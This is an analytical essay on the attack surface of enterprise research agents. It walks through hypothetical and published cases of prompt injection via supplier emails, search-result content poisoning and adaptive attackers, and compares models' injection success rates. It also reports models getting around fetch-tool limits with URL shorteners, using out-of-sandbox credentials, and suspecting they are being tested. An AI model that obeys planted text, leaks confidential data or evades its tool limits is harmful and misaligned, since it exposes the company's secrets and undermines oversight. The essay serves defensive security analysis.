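# How the architecture of an enterprise research agent determines its attack surface

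## What a deployed research agent consists of

A research agent is a system in which a language model works over many steps to plan searches, read the results and write a cited report. OpenAI released one called deep research in February 2025, and Anthropic has since added one called Research to its assistant, Claude. The user types a question and receives the report some minutes later. An enterprise research agent also searches the company's own data, including mail, file stores and customer records. This makes its design a security matter, because a single run combines text that anyone could have written with text the company has to keep private, and the system sends search queries to third parties. How the agent's parts connect determines how many ways an outsider's text can cause a leak, a false conclusion or an action nobody approved.

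An enterprise research agent finds and reports what others have written. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) uses the similar term "AI-research agents" for software that automates scientific work, for instance by modifying code and running experiments.

A purchasing analyst might ask such an agent to compare three battery suppliers, A, B and C, on price, delivery and safety. The agent may use the public web, a mailbox that receives mail from outside the company, and a shared drive. The drive holds both the company's confidential contracts with the suppliers and documents the suppliers sent, such as data sheets and certificates.

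### The parts

The language model takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, which are set in training, and on its context, which is all the text it is given when it produces that output. For the analyst's request, the context holds the operator's standing instructions, her question, and the pages, emails and files retrieved so far. Markers label the source of each part, but the model receives all of it as one sequence, and a sentence in a web page can influence the output just as a sentence in the question can.

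A tool is a function that the surrounding software runs when the model writes a structured call. The software then adds the result to the context. A search tool returns results for a query, usually titles, addresses and short extracts. A fetch tool opens a web address and returns the page. A connector lets the agent read or change company systems; the analyst's agent has one for the mailbox and one for the drive. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which a server offers tools and data to a model.

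The orchestrator is the model or program that plans the research and decides what happens next. It may do all the reading itself or assign tasks to subagents. A subagent is a model instance that carries out one task for the orchestrator, with its own context and tools. Both can run on the same underlying model, because a subagent is distinguished by its separate context.

Long research produces more text than a context can hold, so most systems use summarisation and memory. A summarisation node is a step that replaces text with a shorter version for later steps to use. A subagent that reads twenty pages and returns a paragraph is a summarisation node, even if the system doesn't call it one. Memory is text that the system stores outside the context and loads later, in the same run or another. People often call the context "memory" too, but only stored text remains after the run ends, and it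 can be loaded weeks later.

The last two components are the citation step, which attaches sources to claims, and the report. Citations depend on provenance, the record of which source a piece of text or a claim came from. If an earlier step dropped that record, the citation step has to reconstruct it.

### A request in Anthropic's Research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) traces a request about AI agent companies through these parts. The system first creates a lead agent, the orchestrator. The lead agent plans its approach and immediately saves the plan to memory, because the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the plan could be lost. The lead agent then starts subagents, typically three to five in parallel, and gives each an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits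 of its task.

Each subagent searches on its own. After each batch of results, it reasons about their quality, looks for gaps and refines the next query. It then returns condensed findings, in this case a list of companies, while most of what it read stays in its own context. The lead agent waits for all the subagents to finish and cannot steer them while they run. It combines their findings and decides whether the question needs more work. If so, it starts more subagents. Otherwise, the system passes all the findings to a citation agent, which goes through the documents and the report to find where each citation belongs. The user then receives the finished text.

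Anthropic contrasts this loop with retrieval-augmented generation, an older technique that fetches the stored passages most similar to a question and uses them to answer it. A research agent chooses each search based on the results of earlier ones, so a page it reads early can change which pages it reads later.

Some material can bypass the lead agent. Anthropic suggests that subagents save large outputs, such as code or reports, to external storage and pass back only a reference. This avoids losing information each time an agent restates the work, but it also preserves more of the original wording, including any text written by an attacker.

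On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic does not publish the absolute scores or the questions. Its example task, finding all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, suits the multi-agent design very well. The multi-agent system found the answers by splitting up the job, while the single agent searched slowly and sequentially and failed.

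In Anthropic's data, multi-agent systems use nearly four times as many tokens as single agents (about fifteen times as many as a chat, compared with about four). The extra tokens may account for much of the gain. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of locating hard-to-find information on the web, and Anthropic reports no comparison in which the single agent had an equal token budget. Anthropic also considers multi-agent systems a poor fit for work in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and says most coding tasks are less suitable than research.

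The number of subagents and tool calls also matters for security. Anthropic wrote effort rules into the prompts that might give a direct comparison two to four subagents with 10 to 15 tool calls each. The analyst's question would then involve between 20 and 60 calls, most of which would bring text into some model's context.

These figures are for the Claude models of mid-2025 and may not hold for later ones. Anthropic's help page for Research still describes an agent that runs multiple searches that build on each other, but the page is written for users and does not specify how much of the 2025 design remains.

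### One model with every tool

OpenAI's *Deep research* guide describes a simpler configuration for developers, in which a single model has every tool: web search, file search over uploaded documents, remote MCP servers, and a code interpreter for analysis. The developer must attach at least one data source and can cap the total number of tool calls. The model plans, searches, reads and writes without subagents, and the response lists the calls it made.

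The ChatGPT version described in the same guide adds two steps before research starts. An intermediate model asks clarifying questions, and an intermediate model then rewrites the request in more detail. Developers who want those steps have to build them.

For the analyst, the two designs differ in which texts share a context. With a single model, a supplier's email and a competitor's contract can both be in its context when it writes its next web search. Anthropic's subagents can have distinct tools, so the one that reads the web can work without access to the drive. But Anthropic recommends distinct tools because they make the research more thorough and independent, and does not present them as a security boundary. The subagents' findings are also combined in the lead agent's context. Splitting the work among several agents therefore allows the builder to keep untrusted and confidential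 text apart, but does not ensure it.

OpenAI shut down the models behind its guide, o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research, on 23 July 2026 and recommends GPT-5.6 Sol in their place, according to its *Deprecations* page. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates the beta release of multi-agent orchestration to 9 July 2026, with the GPT-5.6 models. GPT-6.1 Sol, released on 29 September, can also delegate work to subagents within one request. Developers on OpenAI's platform can now choose between a multi-agent design and the single-model arrangement, which was the default with the deep research models.

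The ChatGPT product has changed models more than once. It launched on an early version of o3 and later moved to GPT-5.2, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reported. On its current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises only "the latest models" and lets users pick a legacy one. Anyone applying the result of a security test of "deep research" therefore needs to know the test's date and which model was tested.

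### What a company can attach

Developers using OpenAI's interface have four ways to supply private data. They can paste it into the prompt, upload files to a searchable store (two stores at most), use ready-made connectors to applications such as Dropbox and Gmail, or connect their own MCP server. For the deep research models, that server had to offer exactly two functions, a search that returns results for a query and a fetch that takes an identifier from those results and returns the document.

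In ChatGPT, deep research starts with the public web and any files the user uploads. It can also use connected apps, including subscription data services and document stores such as Google Drive and SharePoint. OpenAI says eligible apps are available automatically when permissions and workspace settings allow, so the agent may be able to search a shared drive without the user selecting it. The agent uses only the apps' read functions. The user can edit the research plan before the run and restrict the web search to named sites. On Enterprise plans, administrators control access by role.

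OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* report that in October 2026 the company retired the connectors that administrators kept in sync and pointed customers to real-time apps for Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams. Each user's existing Google or Microsoft permissions still apply, but if the analyst can open the confidential contracts, those permissions do not stop an agent working through her account from opening them.

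Claude's Research similarly searches Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Docs when the user has connected them, and Anthropic later extended it to any application the user connects. Research requires web search to be on, so a company cannot restrict it to internal documents by turning off web search. The analyst's mixture of web, outside mail and private files is an ordinary setup for the product.

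### Injection, poisoning and the agent's own errors

Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads that the model follows as an instruction. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) lists it first among specific risks, and OpenAI trained the original model to resist malicious instructions it might find online. Suppose someone at supplier B sends the analyst's company a routine-looking quotation containing a passage addressed to any AI system that processes the message. The agent opens the email to collect B's prices, and the model treats the passage as part of its task. Although the analyst never asked it to, it retrieves supplier A's contract from the drive, which B cannot access, and puts the agreed price into a web request that B can observe.

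In prompt injection, the analyst is honest, and the hostile text arrives through a source she allowed the agent to read. This differs from jailbreaking, in which the person using a model tries to get it to break its rules.

Content poisoning is the planting of misleading material that contains no instruction but changes the agent's conclusions. Supplier C could set up a few plausible review sites with invented figures for how long its batteries last. The agent finds them, cites them accurately and ranks C first. It has done what the analyst asked, and a filter that looks for commands in web pages would find none. (Poisoning of training data is a separate attack, which alters the model itself. Here the model stays the same and only its reading matter changes.)

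How easily this works depends partly on how the agent picks its sources. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that early versions of Research consistently chose content farms, sites written to rank high in search engines, over more authoritative sources with lower rankings, such as academic PDFs. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the prompts and reports that this helped. Nobody attacked the system in those tests, but supplier C would benefit from a preference for high-ranking pages because it can buy or engineer a high ranking.

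A misdirected action is one that the user didn't authorise and that results from the agent's own error rather than an attack. While checking supplier A's safety record, for example, the agent might copy a line from A's contract, including the agreed price, into a public search query because the extra detail seems likely to narrow the results. This sends the price outside the company, even though every document the agent read was genuine and harmless. The query is a misdirected action, rather than an ordinary mistake like a wrong figure in the report, because the analyst never authorised the agent to share contract terms externally. Agents do make errors without an attacker, as when early versions of Anthropic's agent started 50 subagents for simple queries.

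The leak that supplier B engineered and the leak that the agent caused by itself can look identical in a log of outgoing requests. To tell them apart, an investigator has to check what was in the model's context before each leak. A filter that catches every hostile email would have prevented only the one that supplier B engineered.

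## Attack surface, and how it differs from the model's own resistance

The attack surface of a research agent is its set of exposed paths, the routes by which text from an entry point can influence a consequential action. An entry point is any place where a model receives text that an outsider can write. A consequential action is an output that sends data out, changes stored state or determines the report's conclusions. The definition includes actions because a hostile email can do little to a system that takes no consequential action after reading it. Security teams often use "attack surface" for the entry points alone, which is too narrow for an agent.

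How the builder connected the parts determines which paths exist, and an engineer can list those paths from the configuration without running an attack. Two other quantities are easy to confuse with the attack surface. One is the chance that the model obeys an injection it has read, which is low if the model's resistance is high. The other is the damage that follows if it obeys. A test result such as "2% of injections succeeded" measures only the chance of obeying, and only for the attacks in that test.

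If path *i* receives *aᵢ* attempts, each attempt succeeds with probability *qᵢ*, and each success causes a loss of *dᵢ*, the expected loss is the sum of *aᵢ* × *qᵢ* × *dᵢ* over all paths. Removing a path removes its term from the sum. A more resistant model lowers *qᵢ*, usually on many paths at once, but leaves every term in place. Restricting what the agent can read or do lowers *dᵢ*. Nobody can fill in real values for *aᵢ*, and an attack can use two paths in sequence, so the formula is useful mainly for distinguishing these quantities.

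### Counting the paths in the battery comparison

In its simplest form, the purchasing analyst's agent is one model with one context. Outsiders' text reaches it through three entry points: web pages, incoming mail, and documents from suppliers on the shared drive. Suppose the agent can take three consequential actions: fetch a web address that the model composed, write to memory, and choose which supplier the report recommends. In a single context, anything the model has read can influence anything it writes afterwards, so every entry point connects to every action, which gives nine exposed paths.

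Of the nine paths, only the three that end in the composed address can carry private data out of the company. A web address can contain almost any text after the site's name, including supplier A's contract price, and whoever runs the site can read that text in the server log. The other six paths can corrupt what the company stores or concludes.

This count assumes that the connectors can only read, so the agent cannot send mail, and that the company accepts that the search provider receives its queries. It also assumes a plain-text report that only the analyst sees. If the report could display images from the web, her browser would request each image from an outside server when she opened the report, and the image's address could contain the contract price. That would be a fourth consequential action, making twelve paths, six of which could leak data.

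Two designs with the same number of paths can differ greatly in what they put at risk. Disconnecting the mailbox leaves six paths, two of which still leak. Letting the agent open only addresses returned by a search also leaves six, but the model can no longer write the contract's text into any of those requests. Splitting the agent into parts with separate contexts can also reduce the number of paths, and some design rules limit which capabilities one agent may combine.

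The three paths that end in the recommendation have to stay, because a research agent whose conclusions didn't depend on what it read would be useless. Every working research agent therefore has some attack surface, and a builder can only choose which other actions the same text can influence.

The count also leaves out the agent's own errors, because they can occur without an entry point. Removing an action can still prevent some of them. For example, an agent cannot accidentally leak the contract price in an address if it has no ability to compose addresses.

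### Trust boundaries and attackers

An outsider's position determines which of these paths they can use. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 34 studies of attacks, defences and measurements, and draws from them five trust boundaries, labelled B1 to B5. A trust boundary is a point where text or authority passes between parties that are trusted to different degrees.

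B1 lies between the user and the agent, because a user's request may be malicious. B2 lies between the agent and the web, where outsiders control the pages and the search ranking. Luo and colleagues call it the widest and most studied of the five. B3 exposes the agent to parties who can insert entries into search results, such as advertisers or a compromised search service, and to anyone who can observe its queries. B5 lies between the report and its readers, who may be people or other agents.

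B4 is inside the agent, between the step that weighs evidence and the step that plans further research. It still counts as a trust boundary because text with no authority, such as a page on supplier C's site, can determine what the agent searches for next. In a multi-agent system, B4 also includes delegation and shared memory. Evidence about this boundary is limited, since only nine of the 34 studies (26.5%) involve the planning stage. None of the studies tests poisoning from end to end on a commercial product.

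As defined, the five boundaries fit an agent that reads only the open web better than one that also reads company systems. The analyst's mailbox and drive contain text from outsiders, as the web does, but B2 covers only search engines and web pages. For an enterprise agent, B2 should also include every connector that brings in material from outside the company. Otherwise, six of the nine paths in the example start somewhere that none of the five boundaries covers.

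Luo and colleagues also sort attackers into levels by what they can do. The examples in the right-hand column apply these levels to the battery comparison.

| Level | What the attacker can do | In the battery comparison |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing: there is no attacker | The agent cites a safety certificate that doesn't exist |
| C1 | Publish their own pages | Supplier C sets up review sites |
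| C2 | Edit pages that belong to others | Supplier C adds a comment to a forum thread that agents often retrieve |
| C3 | Control places in the search results | Supplier C buys an advertisement that the search tool returns as a result |
| C4 | Submit requests to the agent | An employee rewords a forbidden request as research |
| C5 | Observe queries or network traffic | An observer works out that the company may be about to change supplier |
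| C6 | Control a search interface, crawler, tool server or subagent | The operator of a tool server alters the documents it returns |

The levels are more useful as a list of attacker positions than as the weakest-to-strongest ranking the paper presents. An attacker at C5 cannot write into the agent's context, and so cannot use any of the nine paths, but may still learn a good deal from the queries. An attacker at C6 could control several entry points at once. None of the 34 studies examines C6, although a company that connects an outside tool server depends on whoever runs it.

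Supplier B, which sends its hostile text by email, is closest to C1 because it controls only its own text. But its task is easier than the usual C1 attacker's. Luo and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker on the web usually doesn't know the user's question and can't control ranking. B's email arrives regardless of ranking. If B is replying to a request for a quotation, it also knows that someone will soon compare its price, delivery and safety with those of its competitors.

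Luo and colleagues illustrate C0 with fabricated references. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes more active errors. In one group of cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, it used URL shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. The second group still matters when counting paths, because a limit that the model can get around doesn't remove a path. The count has to include every path the tools actually permit, even those the builder didn't intend.

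### One model in eight architectures

*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain et al., 2026) tested how much architecture matters by running the same language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in eight types of agent. Two were built for research, and the others included general frameworks such as AutoGPT and LangGraph.

The tasks were 91 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions with known answers that require facts from more than one document. For each question, the agent proposed a plan, identified sources, answered, cited its evidence and responded to follow-up questions. Meanwhile, the experimenters fed in hostile text over several turns without resetting the conversation. The attacks fell into 14 classes, including retrieval poisoning, manipulation of the plan, delegation attacks, and authorisation confusion, in which the agent loses track of who may instruct it. The simulated attacker could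 write to prompts, web content, tool outputs, shared memory and messages between agents, but had no access to the model's weights or the infrastructure.

Puppala and colleagues counted a security break when the record of a run showed that the agent had called a tool it wasn't allowed to call, passed a forbidden argument to a tool, treated text from someone without authority as a command, or stored a planted directive or a changed goal. A wrong answer counted only if it could be traced to the attack in that record. These answers made up 18% of all breaks, and the other 82% were violations of authority or of the agent's stored state, so a test that checked only the final answers would have missed most breaks.

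The break rate, averaged over the attack classes that applied to each agent, ranged from 0.29 for LangGraph to 0.51 for AutoGPT. The other agents were LlamaIndex (0.34), Open-Researcher (0.36), Deep-Researcher (0.39), OpenDevin (0.42), BabyAGI (0.45) and CrewAI (0.48). Puppala and colleagues attribute the higher rates to a wider range of tools, more retries and weaker separation between planning, memory and tool use. That explanation is plausible, but the agents differ in several of these respects at once, so the ranking cannot show which of them raise the break rate.

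Puppala and colleagues tested this more directly by switching off lasting memory writes, retries and delegation, one at a time, on two of the agents. Without memory writes, breaks from retrieval poisoning and plan manipulation fell by up to 35%. Without retries, the agents were much less exposed to attacks that run up costs. The paper gives no result for switching off delegation. If the 35% is a relative reduction and applies in full to retrieval poisoning, the average rate would fall from 0.47 to about 0.31. Memory therefore seems to account for a substantial part of these breaks in the two agents, though most still occurred with memory writes off.

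Loosening the agents' settings one at a time, for instance by allowing more tools or more retries, raised the break rate for delegation attacks from 0.18 to 0.46 and for abuse of code execution from 0.22 to 0.49. The rates for retrieval poisoning and plan manipulation changed by less than 0.10. A tighter budget or narrower permissions may therefore help against some attacks but do little against those that corrupt the information or plan the agent acts on.

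The scores are means ± standard deviations, and the ranges for neighbouring agents overlap, as with LangGraph (0.29 ± 0.04) and LlamaIndex (0.34 ± 0.05). The gap between LangGraph and AutoGPT (0.51 ± 0.07) is wide enough to take seriously, but the exact order of the agents between them is not reliable. Each agent's average also weights every attack class equally, so wasting money counts as much as following a stranger's instructions.

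The paper's table of exposed agents also conflicts with its text. A tick means that an attack class caused a break in at least 30% of runs under standard settings. Direct prompt injection has a tick for all eight agents, so its average should be at least 0.30, yet the text puts prompt-centred attacks below 0.20. Authorisation confusion has a tick for only one agent. Even if that agent failed every time and the other seven came just under the threshold, the average could not exceed 0.39, but the reported average is 0.54. At least one set of figures must be wrong or rest on a different calculation, so the rates for individual attack classes are best read as rough indications.

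The choice of model also limits the results. Qwen2.5-32B is an older 32-billion-parameter model, far behind those in current commercial products. Puppala and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a second model and report that the relative differences between architectures held, but they don't name that model or give its rates. Differences between architectures are easy to see when the model often obeys hostile text, but if it rarely did, the eight agents could have similar break rates even with all the same paths present.

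### Different models on the same tests

Current models obey far fewer prompt injections than those of a year ago. Most of the published rates come from system cards, in which developers report a new model's test results. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the Claude Opus 5 card, which compares several companies' models on a test of indirect injection (instructions hidden in material the agent reads). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* identifies the test as one by the security firm Gray Swan and adds the figure for Opus 4.8. The older figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* for Opus 4.5 and from VentureBeat for Opus 4.6.

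| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, "very strong" attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 5.5% |
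| Claude Sonnet 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 1 / 15 | 3.1% / 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 43.9% |

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker with probability *q* of succeeding on each one would succeed at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. For Opus 4.5, whose single-attempt rate was 4.7%, this predicts 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Repetition still helps the attacker a great deal, but less than predicted, probably because some test scenarios are easy to attack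 and others resist almost every attempt. If so, an attacker may do better by targeting many companies than by targeting one repeatedly.

In the Opus 4.6 rows, the model resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but attacks succeeded in most cases when it operated a graphical interface. Resistance depends on the setting as well as the model, so a company can't assume that a rate measured in a coding tool will apply to a research agent.

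Even the ranking of models can reverse from one test to another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna was slightly more resistant than the other two on OpenAI's test, but by far the least resistant on Gray Swan's. OpenAI also found that only about 0.05% of direct attacks, typed into the chat, worked against Sol. That figure is of little use for judging a research agent, since the attackers in the battery comparison never type into the chat.

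Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test reported. In the same tests of agent safety, without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious user requests of the models compared. A model that resists injections in outsiders' text (B2) can therefore still fail to refuse malicious requests from its own user (B1).

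None of these tests closely resembles a research run over web pages, mail and company files. VentureBeat compared the injection results that developers had published up to May 2026. It lists results in four settings for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing), one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (connectors) and none for Gemini 3.x. The connector test is closest to the analyst's mailbox, but OpenAI reported only a single score and used known attacks, which it could already have trained the model against.

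### Attackers who adjust to the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or revises after seeing how the target responds. The subtitle of *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) states that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Luo and colleagues cite the paper as part of a wider record of such attacks repeatedly breaking injection defences. The attacker has an advantage because they can study a finished defence and look for what it misses. A defence that stops every attack in a fixed collection may have been fitted to that collection, deliberately or not.

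*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces PIMiner, an automated attacker. It uses a language model to write an injection, check whether it worked, analyse any failure and try again, up to ten times. It also keeps a library of strategies learned from earlier targets and loads the ones that seem most relevant. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, six fixed attacks each succeeded against the small model GPT-5-nano at most 2% of the time, while PIMiner succeeded 53% of the time.

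PIMiner also did well against larger models, including some it hadn't practised on. Within ten attempts on AgentDojo, it succeeded in 86.7% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. On tasks from a public injection competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran at Gray Swan, it succeeded on its first attempt against Sonnet 4.5 in 28.6% of cases, compared with an average of 1.0% for a single attempt by the human competitors. Building the strategy library cost about $20 in queries to the target models, not counting the subscription used to run the attacking model.

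The samples are small, with 21 test cases from the competition and 30 from AgentDojo. PIMiner's success rates of 4.8% and 3.3% against Claude Opus 4.5 amount to one success on each set. The model showed strong resistance compared with the others tested. But it had a 33.6% failure rate within ten attempts in the Gray Swan test reported by The Decoder, so results can differ sevenfold between two tests with the same number of attempts. PIMiner's targets also predate Opus 5, so its results can't show how the newest models would do.

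PIMiner learns after each attempt whether the attack worked, which supplier B might not. If B wants the agent to fetch an address on B's own server, B gets the same information from its server log. If B wants a favourable recommendation in a report that only the analyst reads, it may have to wait for the purchasing decision to find out, so it can't easily refine its text. An attacker can therefore learn fastest on the paths that leak data.

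### Whether better models make architecture unimportant

The number of paths would matter little if *q* were close to zero on every path, because the expected loss would then be close to zero too. Recent results are moving in that direction. Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. Within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan test, attacks on it succeeded in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

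Misdirected actions are also becoming rarer. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems), where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The sandbox's flaws were available to all three models, so the decline reflects a change in the models rather than in the sandbox.

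This argument is serious, and the fixed-model experiments don't refute it. Puppala and colleagues showed that architecture mattered with a weak model. Testing several current models in several research architectures could show how much it matters now, but neither their study nor the system cards include such a test. The objection may well be right for an agent that reads only public web pages, keeps no memory and hands its report to a careful reader. Almost the only thing an attacker can still influence there is the recommendation, and no architecture can prevent that entirely.

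The case is weaker for the analyst's agent, partly because even a low success rate produces some successful attacks when there are many targets. If a supplier sent hostile quotations to 500 companies and each behaved like a case in the Gray Swan test, a 2.0% rate would mean about ten leaks. Even the result of zero in 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, assuming the scenarios were independent random samples. Real attackers don't choose targets at random, so that limit may not hold for them.

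The company may not be running the most resistant model. The analyst may have picked a legacy model, and a multi-agent system may assign the reading to cheaper models, as Anthropic's did with its Sonnet subagents. On the Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded almost three times as often against Sonnet 5 as against Opus 5, and more than twice as often against Luna as against Sol. An architecture that sends cheap subagents to the web therefore exposes its least resistant model to the most hostile text.

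Resistance to injection also does not protect against content poisoning, which threatens the paths that end in the recommendation. Luo and colleagues found that injection was nearly ineffective in their simulated research runs, but pages that only introduced a fictitious evaluation metric put the attacker's product first in 16% to 28% of reports.

There is also some doubt about the test results. Mythos 5.2 and its more widely available version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A low rate in a test is evidence about real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Whether an attack path exists doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. A fetch tool that refuses composed addresses will refuse them whether or not the model thinks it is being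 tested.

Schneier, a security specialist, says developers are getting much better at blocking injection in specific cases but holds that preventing it in general is impossible. After some 6,000 attempts to attack one AI assistant had all failed, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that training appears to make such attacks much harder, but he still advised against deploying a system in which one success could do irreversible damage. The company can delete a corrupted memory entry or check a recommendation before signing a contract, but it can't undo the disclosure once supplier B has read supplier A's price. The three paths that end in a composed address are therefore the ones to remove first, even with the best model available.

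## Search results as a way in: planted instructions and misleading content

Even with the composed-address paths gone, outsiders can still influence the recommendation. For most of them, the easiest way is through the search results, because anyone can publish a page or comment on someone else's.

### How a page reaches the report

A web page must pass several stages of selection before it can influence a report. The search engine ranks pages for the agent's query, and the search tool returns only the first few, often with a snippet (an extract of perhaps 25 words). Some agents write the report from the snippets alone. Others open the full page, take notes on it and keep only the notes. Supplier C's review site can be filtered out at any of these stages. It may rank too low, or the agent may read it and leave it out of the notes. The site can also affect the report's conclusion without being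 cited.

A page that gets through can also influence the agent's later searches. Suppose an early page mentions a battery certification that the analyst didn't ask about. The next query may contain the certification's name, and the search engine will then favour pages that contain it, including pages that would never have ranked for the analyst's own question. Whoever wrote the early page can therefore choose a term for which they have also written the later pages. Pan and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of hijacking in work they call FORGE. As Luo and colleagues summarise it, hostile documents steer the later subtasks, and the contamination spreads from one to the next until it reaches the report. (An unrelated benchmark on polluted product pages is also called FORGE.)

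A checker can confirm that a cited page supports a claim, but the page may still be false. A site can also show one version to the agent's fetch tool and another to people, so that a reader who follows the citation finds nothing wrong. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and found none that examined this technique.

### Why a filter for instructions misses misleading content

According to Luo and colleagues, most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues (2026) found on real web pages are invisible to human readers.

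Luo and colleagues tested a filter for such text, using a language model to check each newly fetched page for commands aimed at an AI. The filter caught every page with a planted instruction and discarded no ordinary pages. But it let through every page of a content-poisoning attack, because those pages contained no commands to detect.

Checking the facts on each page would not fully protect the agent either. Luo and colleagues cite *Lazy Grounding*, a study in which entirely true but irrelevant pages lowered search agents' accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points.

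### Thirteen words on a page that agents already read

An attacker can add text to a page that already ranks well in search and that anyone can post to, such as a forum thread, which avoids having to get a new page ranked. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this attack, which they call WARP, in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They tested three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all running GPT-4o-mini. They used 176 questions in 11 clusters, each containing differently worded questions on one topic, such as antivirus software or cancelling an Xfinity internet contract.

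The attack works only if the same pages turn up whatever the wording. Zhang and colleagues measure this as recurrence. For a page *u*, an agent *A* and a cluster *Q*:

recurrence = (number of questions in *Q* for which *A* retrieves *u*) ÷ (number of questions in *Q*)

A page with a recurrence of 0.5 is retrieved for half the questions in its cluster, so an attacker who edits it reaches the research on those questions without knowing how users will phrase them. Pages on sites where users create the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, made up 17% to 23% of the URLs the agents retrieved. In at least 10 of the 11 clusters, each agent retrieved one or more of these pages for several questions.

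Zhang and colleagues then placed software between the agents and the search engine. For each agent and cluster, they chose the user-written page that the agent had retrieved most often. Whenever the search returned that page, the software added about 13 words praising an invented product or service to the page's snippet. It did nothing when the page didn't appear, and it never changed the live web.

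| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report cited the page | Report named the invented product | Report named it, counting only runs where the search returned the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

In the paper's results, 38% to 51% of reports named the invented product, counting only runs in which the search had returned the altered page. The abstract wrongly describes this range as the share of reports that cited the planted text, and Luo and colleagues repeat that wording. Over all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the product and 34% to 61% cited the page. These all-runs figures are the right measure of the risk to a given question, while the 38% to 51% range describes how an agent treats planted text once it has it.

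The three agents ran the same model, so the differences between them probably come from their design. Co-STORM copies every returned snippet into its store of findings, so it cited the altered page every time the search returned it. OmniThink uses only the passages most similar to the section it is writing, which kept the planted text out of more reports.

The results also varied by topic. When the search returned the altered page, reports named an invented roadside-assistance company in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The cluster of queries most like the analyst's request compared two named vacuum cleaners. For that cluster, Co-STORM and STORM named the invented product in only 14% and 18% of the runs where the search returned the altered page. An agent given a list of suppliers to compare has less reason to add a new name, but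 supplier C would be praising a product already on the list.

People have begun to use such methods outside the laboratory. After a draft of the paper attracted press coverage, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said they were already seeing attempts of this kind. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions adapted from related communities through Co-STORM, and 10% of the reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

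Testing the attack on commercial products would have required publishing planted text, so the study only counted citations. Of the sources Gemini Deep Research cited, 12.1% were user-written pages. Only three of the 748 sources OpenAI's agent cited were user-written, which suggests it was much less exposed, although an agent may read pages it doesn't cite. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, old model, and a current model might repeat the planted text less often.

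### An invented criterion

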